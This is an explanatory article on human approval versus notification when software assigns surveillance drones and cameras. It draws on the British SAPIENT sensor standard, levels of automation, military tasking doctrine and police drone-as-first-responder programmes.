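# Human Approval or Notification When Software Assigns Surveillance Drones and Cameras

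## How software assigns drones and cameras, and where a person can step in

A surveillance system with several drones or movable cameras needs a way to decide which of them watches what. In most control rooms, an operator has done this by hand, studying the pictures from the cameras and then turning a camera or sending a drone. Software can now make that choice in base security, policing and military reconnaissance. People disagree about how much say the operator should keep over each choice.

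An assignment, which military writers call a tasking, is an instruction for a particular drone or camera to watch a particular place, object or person. Under *approval*, the assignment does not start until the operator accepts it. Under *notification*, it starts at once, and the operator is told and may cancel it. Under a *veto window*, the operator has a fixed time to refuse the assignment before it starts automatically. In practice, these differ in what happens if the operator does not respond: the assignment never starts under approval, starts after a delay under a veto window, and continues under notification. Under a *standing rule*, someone decides beforehand which assignments the software may make alone and which need approval. All of these are separate from legal authorisation, the permission that a statute may require from a named officer, judge or authority before surveillance begins.

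The usual reason for automating the choice is operator fatigue. Thomas, Marshall and colleagues note in *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* (2016) that people watching security screens start to miss events, or notice them late, after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous work, and that extra cameras make the problem worse.

### The parts of a SAPIENT system

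SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) is a British design for linking sensors made by different companies. It is a convenient example because its designers have published both the architecture and the messages that pass between its parts. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, funded it jointly with the innovation agency Innovate UK.

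A SAPIENT system has sensor nodes and a central decision module. Each sensor node has one kind of sensor, such as a radar, a thermal imager or a pan-tilt-zoom camera, and a computer that processes its data locally. The node sends short reports ("human, walking, at this position, 90% confidence") and does not normally stream video. The central module combines the reports, estimates the threat, alerts the operator and tells the nodes what to do next. In 2016 this module was called the "high-level decision making module". Dstl's current *SAPIENT Proto Files* call it the "fusion node" and the sensor nodes "edge nodes".

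The module deliberately gives a node only a broad instruction, either an area to watch or a type of target to look for, and the node sets its own angle, focus and zoom. An operator who approved "look at the north gate" would therefore have approved where the node looks but not how closely. The zoom may matter more to a person standing at the gate, because it can determine whether their face is recognisable.

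### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose a radar on the edge of a base picks up someone walking toward the fence. The radar node tracks the movement until its confidence level is high enough to send a report, which typically takes no more than a second. This report is the trigger, and its confidence level can be low. Designers commonly set sensors to report only above 50% confidence, but Thomas and colleagues let some nodes report at levels as low as 20% because the central module can discard reports that other sensors contradict.

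At this stage, an operator has influenced the assignment only through earlier choices. Whoever installs or runs the system can mark zones, rank them, and name the threats that matter in each. In the British demonstration, people and vehicles inside an "allowed zone" set off no alert. An operator can therefore prevent a whole class of assignments by changing the zones, but can't single out this one. If nobody configures the module, it loads a standard setup that protects a given boundary.

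Next the module chooses a sensor. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023), which specifies the system's messages, states that the module is expected to generate most tasks by itself. An approval step would belong here, since a person could refuse the task before any camera has turned or any additional sensor has observed the person at the fence.

The module then sends the chosen camera a "look at" message with the camera's identity, a task number, the word START and coordinates. The camera suspends its current job, looks briefly at that point, and then resumes the job. It returns either a detection or the words "Nothing found". A node may reject a task and give a reason, and the module can stop or pause a task already under way.

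The longer a sensor takes to get into position, the more useful the power to cancel is at this stage. In the example messages that Marshall and colleagues print, the camera has a settling time of one second. No operator can read a notice and cancel the assignment within a second, so if the software only notifies the operator, a camera of that kind will always take its first look. If a drone has a four-minute flight, whether it is scouting for an army or answering an emergency call for a police force, the operator can recall it before it films anything at its destination, although it may already have filmed whatever lay on the way.

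Once the camera is observing, a person can shorten the observation but cannot undo it. A "look at" command ends by itself, so a mistaken one results in only a brief look. A task that tells a node to watch a region tends to last until another task replaces it, so a mistaken one continues until a person or system detects the error. SAPIENT's camera also has a follow mode, in which it adjusts pan, tilt and zoom to keep a detected person in the middle of the frame.

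The module can request a snapshot to show the operator alongside an alert, and the messaging software stores all messages in a database for immediate use or later review. Once a picture has been taken, a person can still decide not to act on it, share it, or keep it. The stored messages would let a reviewer reconstruct which camera the module sent where, and when, but not necessarily who agreed to it. Marshall and colleagues list the fields of a task message (its number, an optional name and description, start and end times, the control word, the region or command), and none is dedicated to a human approver.

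The protocol includes an approval procedure, but software gives the approval. A node's maker can mark certain operating modes, such as a detailed three-dimensional scan, as needing permission. The node must then request permission from the central module before switching to one of those modes, and the module can refuse or instruct it to retry in ten seconds. Marshall and colleagues also provide a channel through which a human operator can override the module. Their example is controlling an "effector", a device such as a jammer that acts on a target, rather than turning a camera.

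### Scoring the possible assignments

Thomas and colleagues distinguish automatic systems, which follow a script, from autonomous ones, which adjust their actions to optimise some measure. SAPIENT's central module is autonomous in this sense, so a supervisor has no script to read in advance and can predict where a camera will turn only by working through the optimisation's calculations.

The module considers a very large number of combinations of tasks and scores each by how much it should improve knowledge of the current threats. Thomas and colleagues call the process information-theoretic without printing the formula. The textbook measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p* is the probability that a zone contains an intruder, the uncertainty in bits is

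H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is one half, and zero when the answer is certain either way. The value of pointing a camera at the zone is the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected to remain afterwards, averaged over what the camera might report.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a site that has too few sensors, just two pan-tilt-zoom cameras for two zones. A "secure area" ranks first and a power building ranks second. At the start, one camera searches each zone. A possible intruder then appears at the power building. The module calculates that the risk of taking the other camera off the secure area is acceptable, and turns both cameras toward the intruder. With the secure area uncovered, uncertainty about it grows. After a while the module sends one camera back to check the area, then returns it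 to the intruder, and repeats the cycle. This alternation results from the scoring, since no rule prescribes it.

An example with invented numbers shows why a camera might return to an area it had left. Suppose the module estimates a 5% chance of an intruder in the secure area, which is 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and a report from the power building puts the chance there at 50%, or 1 bit. A camera that could settle whether an intruder is present would gain more information at the power building. Once its pictures raise the probability there to 95%, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. Meanwhile, someone could have entered the secure area unseen, so the module's estimate for that area has risen to, say, 20%, or 0.72 bits. A camera now turns back to the secure area because it can gain more information there.

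A score based on entropy alone would send both cameras away from an intruder they had firmly identified, even while the intruder climbed the fence, because there would be almost nothing more to learn. SAPIENT avoids this with a planning strategy that weights searching for threats, locating them and identifying them, and that can favour taking pictures of a known threat over searching for new ones. An experienced operator can change the strategy, and so has considerable control over where the cameras go. The operator exercises this control before any particular person has come into view.

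An operator asked to approve the first move in the two-camera case would have to judge whether the movement at the power building is worth a second camera and whether the secure area can do without one. A picture from the power building would help the operator judge only the first. SAPIENT's display helps with the second by shading the map darker where the module has less information. The module also warns the operator when gaps in coverage make its assessment of possible threats very uncertain.

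### What the demonstration established

The designers showed the system to military and civil visitors in September 2015, with two pan-tilt-zoom cameras, three thermal imagers, four radars and four laser scanners around a fenced compound. In the hardest of three staged attacks, intruders approached from both sides and disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal imager, leaving one whole side of the fence uncovered. The module turned a camera and a radar toward the gap and occasionally sent them back to check the site entrance. The government's announcement, *Plug and play autonomous sensors* (2015), stressed that the system had worked "all without human control".

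That is good evidence that such a system can run, but not of how often it assigns the right sensor. Thomas and colleagues state that "no performance metrics were sought or gathered", and that the day was meant to show off capabilities and provoke discussion. No one can now check what the pan-tilt-zoom cameras did, because the team took no screenshots from them and did not record the video. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* claims that the demonstrations "comprehensively" validated operation without constant human control, which is a much stronger claim than the designers made.

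SAPIENT has nonetheless gone from prototype to standard. The Ministry of Defence has adopted it for systems that detect and counter drones, and the British Standards Institution publishes the specification for free as BSI Flex 335. The ministry's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, describes its adoption as the basis of a NATO standardisation recommendation as still in progress, while Defence Online (2026) treats it as done, under the reference STANREC/AEDP-4869. Dutch forces used SAPIENT-compliant equipment to intercept drones during the NATO summit in The Hague on 24 and 25 June 2025, according to British government statements in Unmanned Airspace's *SAPIENT helps intercept drones at NATO summit*. In April 2026, the radar software company Cambridge Pixel used the standard at a NATO exercise in Romania.

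The ministry argues on the same guidance page that these threats demand a speed of response that "precludes manual analysis". This is plausible for a fast drone but less obviously true of a person on foot outside a fence, the threat SAPIENT's designers started with.

### Two drones, three incidents

The two-camera case depended on uncertainty, but the same difficulty appears in the simplest assignment problem, where the software only tries to save time. For example, a site might have two drones when three incidents begin at once: a fence alarm, a van stopped by the road, and a report of someone near a power cabinet. Each drone can attend to one incident at a time.

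| Travel time | Fence alarm | Stopped van | Power cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 min | 3 min | 7 min |
| Drone B | 4 min | 6 min | 8 min |

There are six ways to send the two drones to two different incidents. Sending A to the van and B to the fence takes the least total flying time, 7 minutes. Swapping them takes 8. Because the power cabinet is far away, every plan that includes it takes at least 10, so software that minimises total travel time leaves it unwatched until a drone comes free, regardless of what is happening there.

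Giving the incidents different weights changes which one goes unwatched. If the fence and the van count equally, and watching the cabinet is worth more than three extra minutes of flying, the best plan is now to send A to the fence and B to the cabinet, which leaves the van unwatched. No set of weights covers all three. Every assignment is also a decision not to look somewhere else, but a message that reads "Drone B to fence alarm: approve?" omits what will go unwatched.

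Such a message can also mislead by showing one drone's assignment without the other's. In the quickest plan, drone A goes to the van, three minutes away, instead of the fence alarm, two minutes away. An operator who saw only that assignment might well refuse it as a mistake. It makes sense because drone B is much better placed for the fence than for the van.

*Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) defines the general problem as allocating a set of tasks to a set of drones so that the probability of success is as high as possible. A central planner can search for the best allocation, but the computation may take too long when there are many drones and variables. One alternative is an auction, in which each drone reports how well it could do a task, a coordinator gives the task to the best bidder, and the process repeats for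 the next task. Auctions handle large numbers better but can miss the best plan. In the example above, an auction that began with the fence alarm would assign it to A and leave B with the van, which would take a minute longer than necessary.

Mendes Pedro and Schulte's own proposal is for a helicopter pilot who has to fly and direct drones at the same time. The pilot picks a broad task from a menu, the software proposes a plan covering every drone it means to use, and the pilot accepts the plan or asks for another. The pilot can also keep some drones out of the software's control. Approving a whole plan addresses the problem of a single assignment that looks odd on its own, but it means the pilot approves many decisions at once. The pilot has much less to do in reconnaissance than in an attack. In an attack, the pilot must confirm that each target is a threat and, afterwards, that it has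 been destroyed. For reconnaissance, the pilot mainly chooses a point or an area and says whether the search is urgent. The design is still a concept, which German Army pilots are to test in a simulator.

### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater manipulators and sensors, introduced a scale for these arrangements. Later papers usually print a version with ten levels.

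| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Notification |
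| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | |

Notification fits level 7 imperfectly. That level requires the computer to inform the person but does not specify whether the person can then cancel anything. It therefore also includes notices without a cancel button, which give the operator much less control. A standing rule has no single level because it applies different levels to different kinds of assignment. Deciding which assignments require approval and which require only notification is a separate design problem.

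Human-factors researchers call approval "management by consent" and the looser arrangements "management by exception". In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan illustrate both terms with the American Patriot air-defence missile. An operator must approve each launch in the missile's semi-automatic mode, but has about 15 seconds to veto a launch in its automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues call this veto window management by exception. Other writers use the same phrase for systems that act first and report afterwards, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether a person can refuse before the system acts or only afterwards.

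The Patriot also shows that a system's level of automation in use can differ from its level on paper. Crews typically left it in automatic mode, and Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to identify false radar targets or establish by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. A 15-second veto window would account for most of the delay for a camera that turns in one second, but would add little to a drone's four-minute flight.

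A single rating for a whole system can also hide differences between its stages. Cummings and colleagues cite a proposal from 2000, by Parasuraman and others, to rate four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. SAPIENT's rating would vary by stage. Its laser scanner discards detections it classifies as insignificant without sending them to the central module or the operator, which is near the top of the scale. The module's camera assignments appear as red cones on the operator's map, which is closer to level 7. Even an operator who could veto every camera assignment would have no influence over the discarded detections, which might have led to different assignments.

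### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Policy documents and sales material mostly describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop" instead of using either vocabulary. "In the loop" usually means that the system waits for a person's decision, and "on the loop" usually means that it proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. The terms roughly separate level 5 (in the loop) from level 7 (on the loop), but level 6 could be either.

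Even specialists do not keep to the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop". Marshall and colleagues write "man-in-the-loop" for the channel through which a SAPIENT operator overrides the central module, although a person who overrides a running system is usually said to be on the loop. Cummings and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop simulations" to mean experiments with human participants. The phrases also leave out most of what a designer has to decide, including which stage of the assignment the person controls and what the system does when nobody answers. An operator who approves every turn of every camera would meet a requirement for "a human in the loop", and so would a helicopter pilot who accepts a plan for a dozen drones with one press of a button.

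## The case for approving each assignment

The arguments for approval come mostly from civil-liberties organisations that want police to fly fewer drones, and from armed forces, which are always short of drones. Both were writing mainly about decisions by officers and staff, but their reasoning also applies to software because it concerns the people under observation and the places left unwatched.

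### Four premises

The case starts from the claim that watching someone itself needs a reason. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made this claim in a 2023 white paper, which Abrams presented to Oregon's legislature in *Testimony in Opposition to Senate Bill 238* (2025). Stanley argues that people who know the police may be watching start to consider how innocent acts look from above. A father showing his son wrestling moves in the yard might worry that an officer will mistake them for a fight. If Stanley is right, whoever wants to watch should have to give a reason, and an assignment that starts by default wrongly puts the burden on whoever objects.

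Sending a drone can do less harm than not sending one. Stanley recounts a call about a man waving a gun. A drone arrived before the officers and showed that he was holding a gun-shaped cigarette lighter. Without the drone, frightened officers might have shot him. Police Magazine, replying to the ACLU in 2023, argued that such programmes had probably saved lives. An operator with the power to refuse flights could refuse one like this, so the case for approval depends on operators who weigh reasons well.

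Refusing an assignment also prevents harm that cancelling it later cannot. Suppose an operator is equally good at spotting a wrong assignment under approval and under notification. Let *p* be the probability that an assignment is wrong, *d* the probability that the operator spots the error, and *h* the harm it does between its start and its cancellation. On average, approval then prevents

*p* × *d* × *h*

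more harm per assignment than notification does. For a drone with a four-minute flight, *h* is close to zero if the operator cancels on the way, so approval gains little. For a drone that is already overhead when the software tells it to follow someone, the harm begins at once. The formula leaves out messages that nobody answers, which let a wrong assignment run on only under notification.

The case also assumes that having to approve an assignment makes someone state the reason for it. Under the U.S. Army's 2012 manual on information collection, staff officers who assign a task to a unit specify what to collect, where, when, for how long and why. But police records show that the reason can easily become a formality. Chula Vista, the Californian city that started the first American drone-as-first-responder programme, publishes the time, purpose, destination and route of every flight. Stanley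 commends this, but found that many of the purposes were missing or as vague as "unknown problem". Requiring a reason improves decisions only if someone refuses flights when none is given.

The remaining premise, which comes from armed forces, is that scarce sensors should go where a responsible person has decided they matter most. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/23* (2023), a doctrine note on surveillance and reconnaissance, states that there are rarely enough sensors for every request. This premise supports human control of priorities more clearly than approval of each assignment, since software like SAPIENT's can apply priorities that a person has already set. Approving each assignment helps when the person knows something the priorities don't reflect, such as that a patrol is about to cross a bridge.

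### What civil-liberties groups ask for

Civil-liberties groups' main demands about police drones do not include approval of each flight, and having an operator click to approve flights would satisfy few of those demands. *Curbs Needed on Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (Stanley, 2024) reports that some ACLU affiliates, including those in California, want the most sweeping measure, an outright ban.

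Other demands concern whether a programme should exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants communities to have a say in whether the police acquire drones, as well as how they use them. In a 2023 white paper, the ACLU asked communities to hold off on new first-responder programmes until the results of existing ones were clearer. Little more than a dozen existed then. By February 2026, according to TechSpot's summary of an EFF article, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received the federal waivers they need to start one.

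Limits on purpose apply to individual flights. The ACLU's *Domestic Drones* would allow a police flight only with a warrant, in an emergency, or on "specific and articulable grounds" for expecting evidence of a particular crime. The Los Angeles police policy, as LAist reports it, sets a narrower limit by prohibiting the recording of gatherings that the First Amendment protects. A judge, rather than the drone's operator, issues a warrant. Abrams was defending Oregon's warrant requirement against a bill that would have loosened it.

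Stanley comes closest to demanding approval when he discusses protests and other public gatherings. He wants a strong presumption against flying drones over them. If a community allows such flights anyway, he wants police to document their reasons for each one. He says they should consider the size of the event, whether they have solid evidence that disorder is likely, how politically sensitive the subject is, and what local people think of the drone. He sees no reason to fly over a group of 20 people, about the size of a gathering in Asheville, North Carolina, where a resident complained of a police drone overhead.

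Human approval can't replace limits on what drones may be used for. In Chula Vista, police staff have sent drones to calls about a water leak, noisy music and a ball bouncing off a garage. Those flights already had human approval, but no rule excluded such calls.

However, someone still has to apply a limit on purpose, by judging whether a particular call is an emergency or whether the grounds for suspicion are specific enough. Officers who choose and fly each mission can make that judgement as they do so. Beryl Lipton of EFF told The Appeal, for *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*, that AI, rather than a human, increasingly pilots the drone from one spot to another. If software also chose the destination, an approval step could be the only time a person checked a flight against the rules before it began.

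### Who may task a military drone

Military staffs call information gathering "collection", and they divide its management into two jobs. One is to decide what the force needs to find out, and the other is to decide which sensor to use and how.

Suppose a battalion wants to know whether trucks are crossing a certain bridge at night. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Commander's Handbook for Persistent Surveillance*, the battalion has to justify the request and give the latest time an answer would still be useful. A manager checks whether anyone already has the information, and returns the request with an explanation if it fails review. British staff also return requests from people with no authority to make them. They rank the rest by the commander's stated priorities and assign sensors in that order until none are left. If the bridge ranks too low, the request waits for the next planning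 round.

The American military calls the power to validate and rank these requests collection management authority. Under the 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on intelligence support, a single leader holds this authority, normally the intelligence director of a regional command, who may delegate it. The force commander approves the resulting plan. An order then goes to a unit, which makes the final choice of aircraft or other equipment.

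So a named person would have approved the purpose of a drone watching the bridge and its place in the ranking, but nobody senior would have approved its route or camera direction. This follows a principle of British doctrine that orders specify what a unit should achieve and leave the method to the unit. It is weaker support for approving each assignment than it first appears, because one approved task can involve hundreds of camera movements.

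Diverting a drone mid-mission gets closer attention. Suppose a drone has spent six hours watching a house to learn who visits, and a patrol nearby asks for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want three parties to agree: the unit running the surveillance, the unit making the new request, and the managers of the aircraft. They should weigh the patrol's need against the commander's most important questions, and consider how long the drone would be away and whether another sensor could give similar coverage, even if it's worse. According to the handbook, any change in the available sensors during such a mission could make the surveillance fail. For example, if a visitor leaves during the gap, the six hours of watching may be wasted.

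*Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams* (Almirao, da Silva and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to keep people in these decisions when drones largely fly themselves. In its imagined mission, three operators each supervise several drones, and a commander can ask for a drone to move from one operator's area to another's. The operators have to hand it over and work out timing and availability. Requiring them to agree gives a say to whoever is about to lose the drone. SAPIENT's software made a similar trade-off when it took a camera off the secure area, but it assessed the risk by itself.

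British doctrine has a faster procedure for urgent requests. One "empowered" manager weighs the request against the current plan, usually over secure chat, and can redirect a sensor already in use. The UK Ministry of Defence requires written procedures that set out the limits of this manager's authority and who decides beyond them, and staff must record the decisions. These documents are good evidence of what armed forces consider prudent, but they don't test whether the procedures lead to better sensor placement.

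### Maven Smart System: software recommends, a person decides

Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, ranks options for a person to choose from. Its published demonstrations concern choosing a weapon, but the same steps could be used to choose a camera. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a drone or satellite feed. Once the user selects the target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Nothing is launched until the user picks one and orders the strike.

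Offering a list of options is closer to level 3 on the ten-level scale, where the computer narrows the options to a few, than to level 5, where the person accepts or rejects one suggestion. A list helps because simple approval messages hide the alternatives. A surveillance version could show three available drones and what each would stop watching if reassigned.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people. These figures show that work can proceed very quickly even when a human decision is required. CSIS also claims that this speed involves no loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about output and staffing.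 Better evidence would be how often users reject the top-ranked option and whether they are right to do so.

### An empty gate and a departing protester

A radar might detect possible movement at the gate of a military base. The software would then turn a camera toward the gate, and the camera would show nobody there.

Approval would have achieved very little. The operator couldn't have known that the gate was empty without turning the camera, and anyone there would have had little reason to expect privacy at the entrance to a base. The camera settles in a second, so very little harm could occur before the operator cancelled, and the reason for looking is always that a sensor detected movement. Asking could be justified only if cameras were scarce, because the operator might have good grounds to refuse if the camera had to leave a more important area.

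Now consider a police drone hovering over a protest march. One marcher walks away quickly, and the software tells the drone to follow.

Any earlier approval of the flight would have been based on facts about the crowd, such as its size or a credible risk of violence, and none of those is a reason to follow one person home. Within minutes the drone could show which car the marcher gets into, whom they meet, or which clinic or place of worship they enter. Cancelling would stop the pursuit, but the operator would already have seen whatever the drone had shown. Stanley argues that many people who fear the police will stay away from protests if they expect the police to record them, and a marcher who notices the drone has reason to expect to be recorded.

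Police can reduce the harm by not recording. A San Antonio officer told a conference that the department doesn't record when it monitors crowds at large events. This limits what others can do with the pictures later, but an officer watching live could still learn where the marcher lives. *Police Magazine* argued that short battery life prevents the privacy violations the ACLU fears. That offers some reassurance about all-day surveillance of a neighbourhood, but it wouldn't prevent a ten-minute pursuit.

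Requiring operators to write down a reason would also help here, because they would have to notice whether it was a good one. "Left the march quickly" is a poor reason, while "threw a bottle at an officer" might justify following the person until police on the ground can stop them. The argument from scarcity also applies, since the drone would be leaving the crowd it was sent to watch.

But approval protects the marcher only if the approver is willing to refuse. In the white paper Abrams submitted, Stanley recounts how the crew of a New York police helicopter over a bicycle protest in 2004 turned its night-vision camera on a couple on a dark rooftop balcony. The crew chose that target themselves, so asking them to approve it would have changed nothing. Stanley also describes police watching some protests to intimidate, especially where they dislike the message. For these cases, the military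 rule on diversions is a better model than a single operator's consent, because it requires agreement from someone other than the person who wants the pictures.

### Trivial assignments and emergencies

One objection, which the gate illustrates, is that most assignments are too trivial to be worth a person's attention. One reply is to approve them in batches. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence*, the joint force commander identifies urgent, high-priority needs and validates them in advance. The air commander can then consider diverting aircraft to them during a mission without first establishing that they matter.

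Another reply is to have an operator approve a whole mission, such as "search the northern fence until dawn." The software could then control every camera movement within that mission but would need fresh approval to do anything else. The operator would no longer receive the request about the gate but would still receive the one about the marcher, because following an individual is a different mission from watching a crowd.

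Both replies weaken the approval they are meant to preserve. The more assignments a person approves at once, the less they know about each, and an approval that covers "any vehicle near the fence" is effectively a standing rule. Approving a batch is real approval only if the approver can see each place or person on the list and remove any of them.

Another objection is that some emergency assignments can't wait for human approval. Civil-liberties groups largely accept this. ACLU policy allows police to use drones without a warrant in emergencies, and Abrams pointed out that Oregon's warrant rule already had an exception for urgent cases. Stanley adds that police who keep their drones away from a protest can still launch one quickly if fighting breaks out.

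If emergencies are exempt from approval, it is difficult to decide who should declare one. An exemption for every call to 911, the American emergency number, would cover most of what first-responder drones do, and many of those calls turn out not to be emergencies. Some departments could also send drones in response to acoustic gunshot detectors. EFF warns that this would concentrate surveillance where the microphones are, and that a disproportionate number of them are in Black communities. If an alert alone could launch a drone, residents there would have more unapproved flights overhead than people elsewhere. A dispatcher who had to confirm the alert before launch could at least check it against other calls from the area, though this would cause some delay.

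## The case for notification with a power to cancel

A dispatcher who has to confirm a gunshot alert before a drone launches will often have no 911 call to check it against. Police in Pueblo, Colorado, had 3,383 alerts in two years from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that locates gunfire, but received 911 calls about only 608 of them. SoundThinking, which sells the network, published these figures in *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration* and attributes the gap to unreported gunfire, though some of the alerts may also have been false. Sending a drone may be the quickest way to check whether an alert is real.

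Supporters of notification argue that a sensor should start moving while a person checks the reason for the assignment and decides whether to cancel it, because looking is often the only way to learn whether a place is worth looking at. This makes sense if the operator can easily reverse a mistake and waiting would mean missing something worth seeing. Supporters add that software makes too many assignments for anyone to approve individually, and that operators should save their attention for the few that look wrong. These assumptions hold better for some sensors than for others.

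### What cancelling can undo

An operator can correct a mistaken assignment by turning the camera back or recalling the drone on its way. Police already redirect drones in flight when a more urgent call comes in, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a briefing from CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates police technology.

Cancelling can reverse a drone's movement, but it can't restore the charge the drone has used or undo what the operator has already seen. Police told CJTTEC that docks can take a long time to recharge a drone, and the department in Redmond, Washington, found that being unable to swap batteries quickly made its responses less efficient. A mistaken launch uses little charge if the pilot cancels it after one minute, but one that lasts twenty minutes may leave the dock without a ready drone when the next call arrives.

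Reversibility is a good argument for notification when software briefly points a fixed camera at a gate, but a poor one when it sends a drone to follow a protester home.

### Frequent assignments and limited attention

Suppose two cameras at a military base each change target every 30 seconds. An operator who had to approve every change would get a request every 15 seconds and have little time left to look at the pictures. Under notification, the operator could let most changes go ahead without responding.

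Police drones launch much less often. Pueblo's gunshot alerts come to about five a day. Miami Beach police flew just over 280 first-responder flights during the World Cup, or about seven a day over roughly 40 days, according to the drone maker Skydio's webinar *Inside Miami Beach PD's DFR Program* (2026). Las Vegas police, who flew more than any other American force in 2025 according to DroneXL (2026), logged just over 10,000 flights, or about 27 a day. Emergencies cluster, so a Saturday night will be busier than average, but a staffed control room could approve 27 launches a day. The number of assignments is therefore a good argument against requiring human approval for every camera movement, including those of a drone's camera once it is overhead, but a poor one against requiring it for launches.

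SAPIENT's designers base their argument on the limits of operators' attention. Thomas and colleagues add that people's attention lapses after 20 to 30 minutes of watching screens, and that these lapses get worse when the operator also has to answer radios and telephones or interpret something as hard to read as a radar plot. They want software to do the watching and give the operator a ranked list of alerts. They staged a two-sided attack in their demonstration because an operator busy with a diversion on one side is more likely to miss an intruder on the other. Requests to approve camera movements would compete for the operator's attention at that moment.

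This is a convincing reason to let software search the pictures, but a weaker reason to prefer notification to approval, because an approval request also alerts the operator. Notification may even bring the original problem back, since an operator who reads a long series of correct notices is again waiting for a rare event, an incorrect one.

The argument would be stronger if software could identify its own doubtful assignments and highlight them. SAPIENT does this to some extent when it warns the operator about gaps in coverage. But software can't flag a mistake that comes from something missing in its data. For example, it might keep assigning a camera to follow a friendly patrol because nobody had entered the patrol's route.

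### What waiting loses

Ten minutes after someone cuts a hole in a fence, the hole will still be there but the person may be gone. The first time Pueblo police used a drone linked to ShotSpotter, the gunmen had already fled. SoundThinking reports that the drone still arrived soon enough for its thermal camera to show where the shell casings lay. A later drone might have missed them because casings cool.

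Miami Beach police described a similar case in the Skydio webinar. A number-plate camera detected a stolen motorcycle, and a drone followed it as the rider drove against traffic. Rather than chase him, officers stayed a block away, out of his sight. The drone's pilot saw him leave the motorcycle, throw away his shirt and hat, and walk off casually, and officers arrested him after a short chase on foot. Lieutenant Ray Diaz said that without the drone, police would probably have received a call half an hour later about an abandoned scooter. The department chose this example to show its programme at its best. It is good evidence that a drone can capture brief events, but not that waiting a few seconds for approval would have made the drone miss them.

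The way Miami Beach handles number-plate matches better illustrates the case for notification, even though people do all of it. One specialist checks that the match is valid while another launches the drone, whereas an approval rule would make the second specialist wait for the first. If the match is wrong, the police have wasted a short flight, and if it is right, the check has not delayed the drone.

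Whether an assignment should start before the operator reviews it depends on which mistakes are worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 assignments, 100 of them wrong, and the operator can spot half of the wrong ones. Suppose also that waiting for approval makes the sensor arrive too late in 5% of the 900 good assignments. Requiring approval would stop 50 wrong assignments before they began but spoil 45 good ones. With notification, the operator would cancel the same 50 after they had started, and the 45 good ones would succeed.

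These numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. Notification is clearly better if the wrong assignments briefly observe an empty gate and the good ones catch intruders. But if the wrong ones follow innocent people home, 50 of those might well be worse than 45 missed observations.

### Federal waivers for police drones

Outside the armed forces, this choice now arises mainly in drone-as-first-responder programmes. These programmes need waivers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that let pilots fly drones beyond their sight. The FAA made its waiver process much faster in April 2025. It granted more than 1,000 waivers between then and February 2026, compared with 976 in the previous seven years, according to EFF.

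These numbers overstate how many drones are flying, because a department may hold a waiver, which is permission to fly, without having started a programme (DroneXL, 2026). Writing after the FAA's change, CJTTEC estimated that only several dozen agencies had a running programme, though it said the exact number was unknown.

A waiver also does not specify who decides where a drone goes. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), a set of published answers to applicants, calls drone as first responder "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". The answers deal with avoiding other aircraft and protecting people on the ground. The standard waiver is based on one pilot for each drone, and the FAA considers case by case any request for one pilot to fly several.

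Some agencies have obtained that permission. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (2026) reports that Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four drones. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026, and 12 more agencies in March, including the police in New York City, San Francisco and Omaha. The announcement did not include the conditions attached to each waiver. Sunflower Labs, which makes drones for private security, announced in May 2026 that the FAA would let one of its pilots fly six.

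Multi-drone flying is meant to save staff, which makes notification more attractive. Skydio's webinar *Scaling DFR* (2026) promoted it as a way for departments to employ fewer pilots and handle overlapping calls. Requiring a pilot to approve every movement of four drones would reduce that saving.

### Which drones launch themselves

Companies use "autonomous" for a drone that flies itself, a drone that launches itself, or both. CJTTEC applies the word to a system from the manufacturer BRINC in which staff still assign the drone by typing an address, and the drone then finds its own way there.

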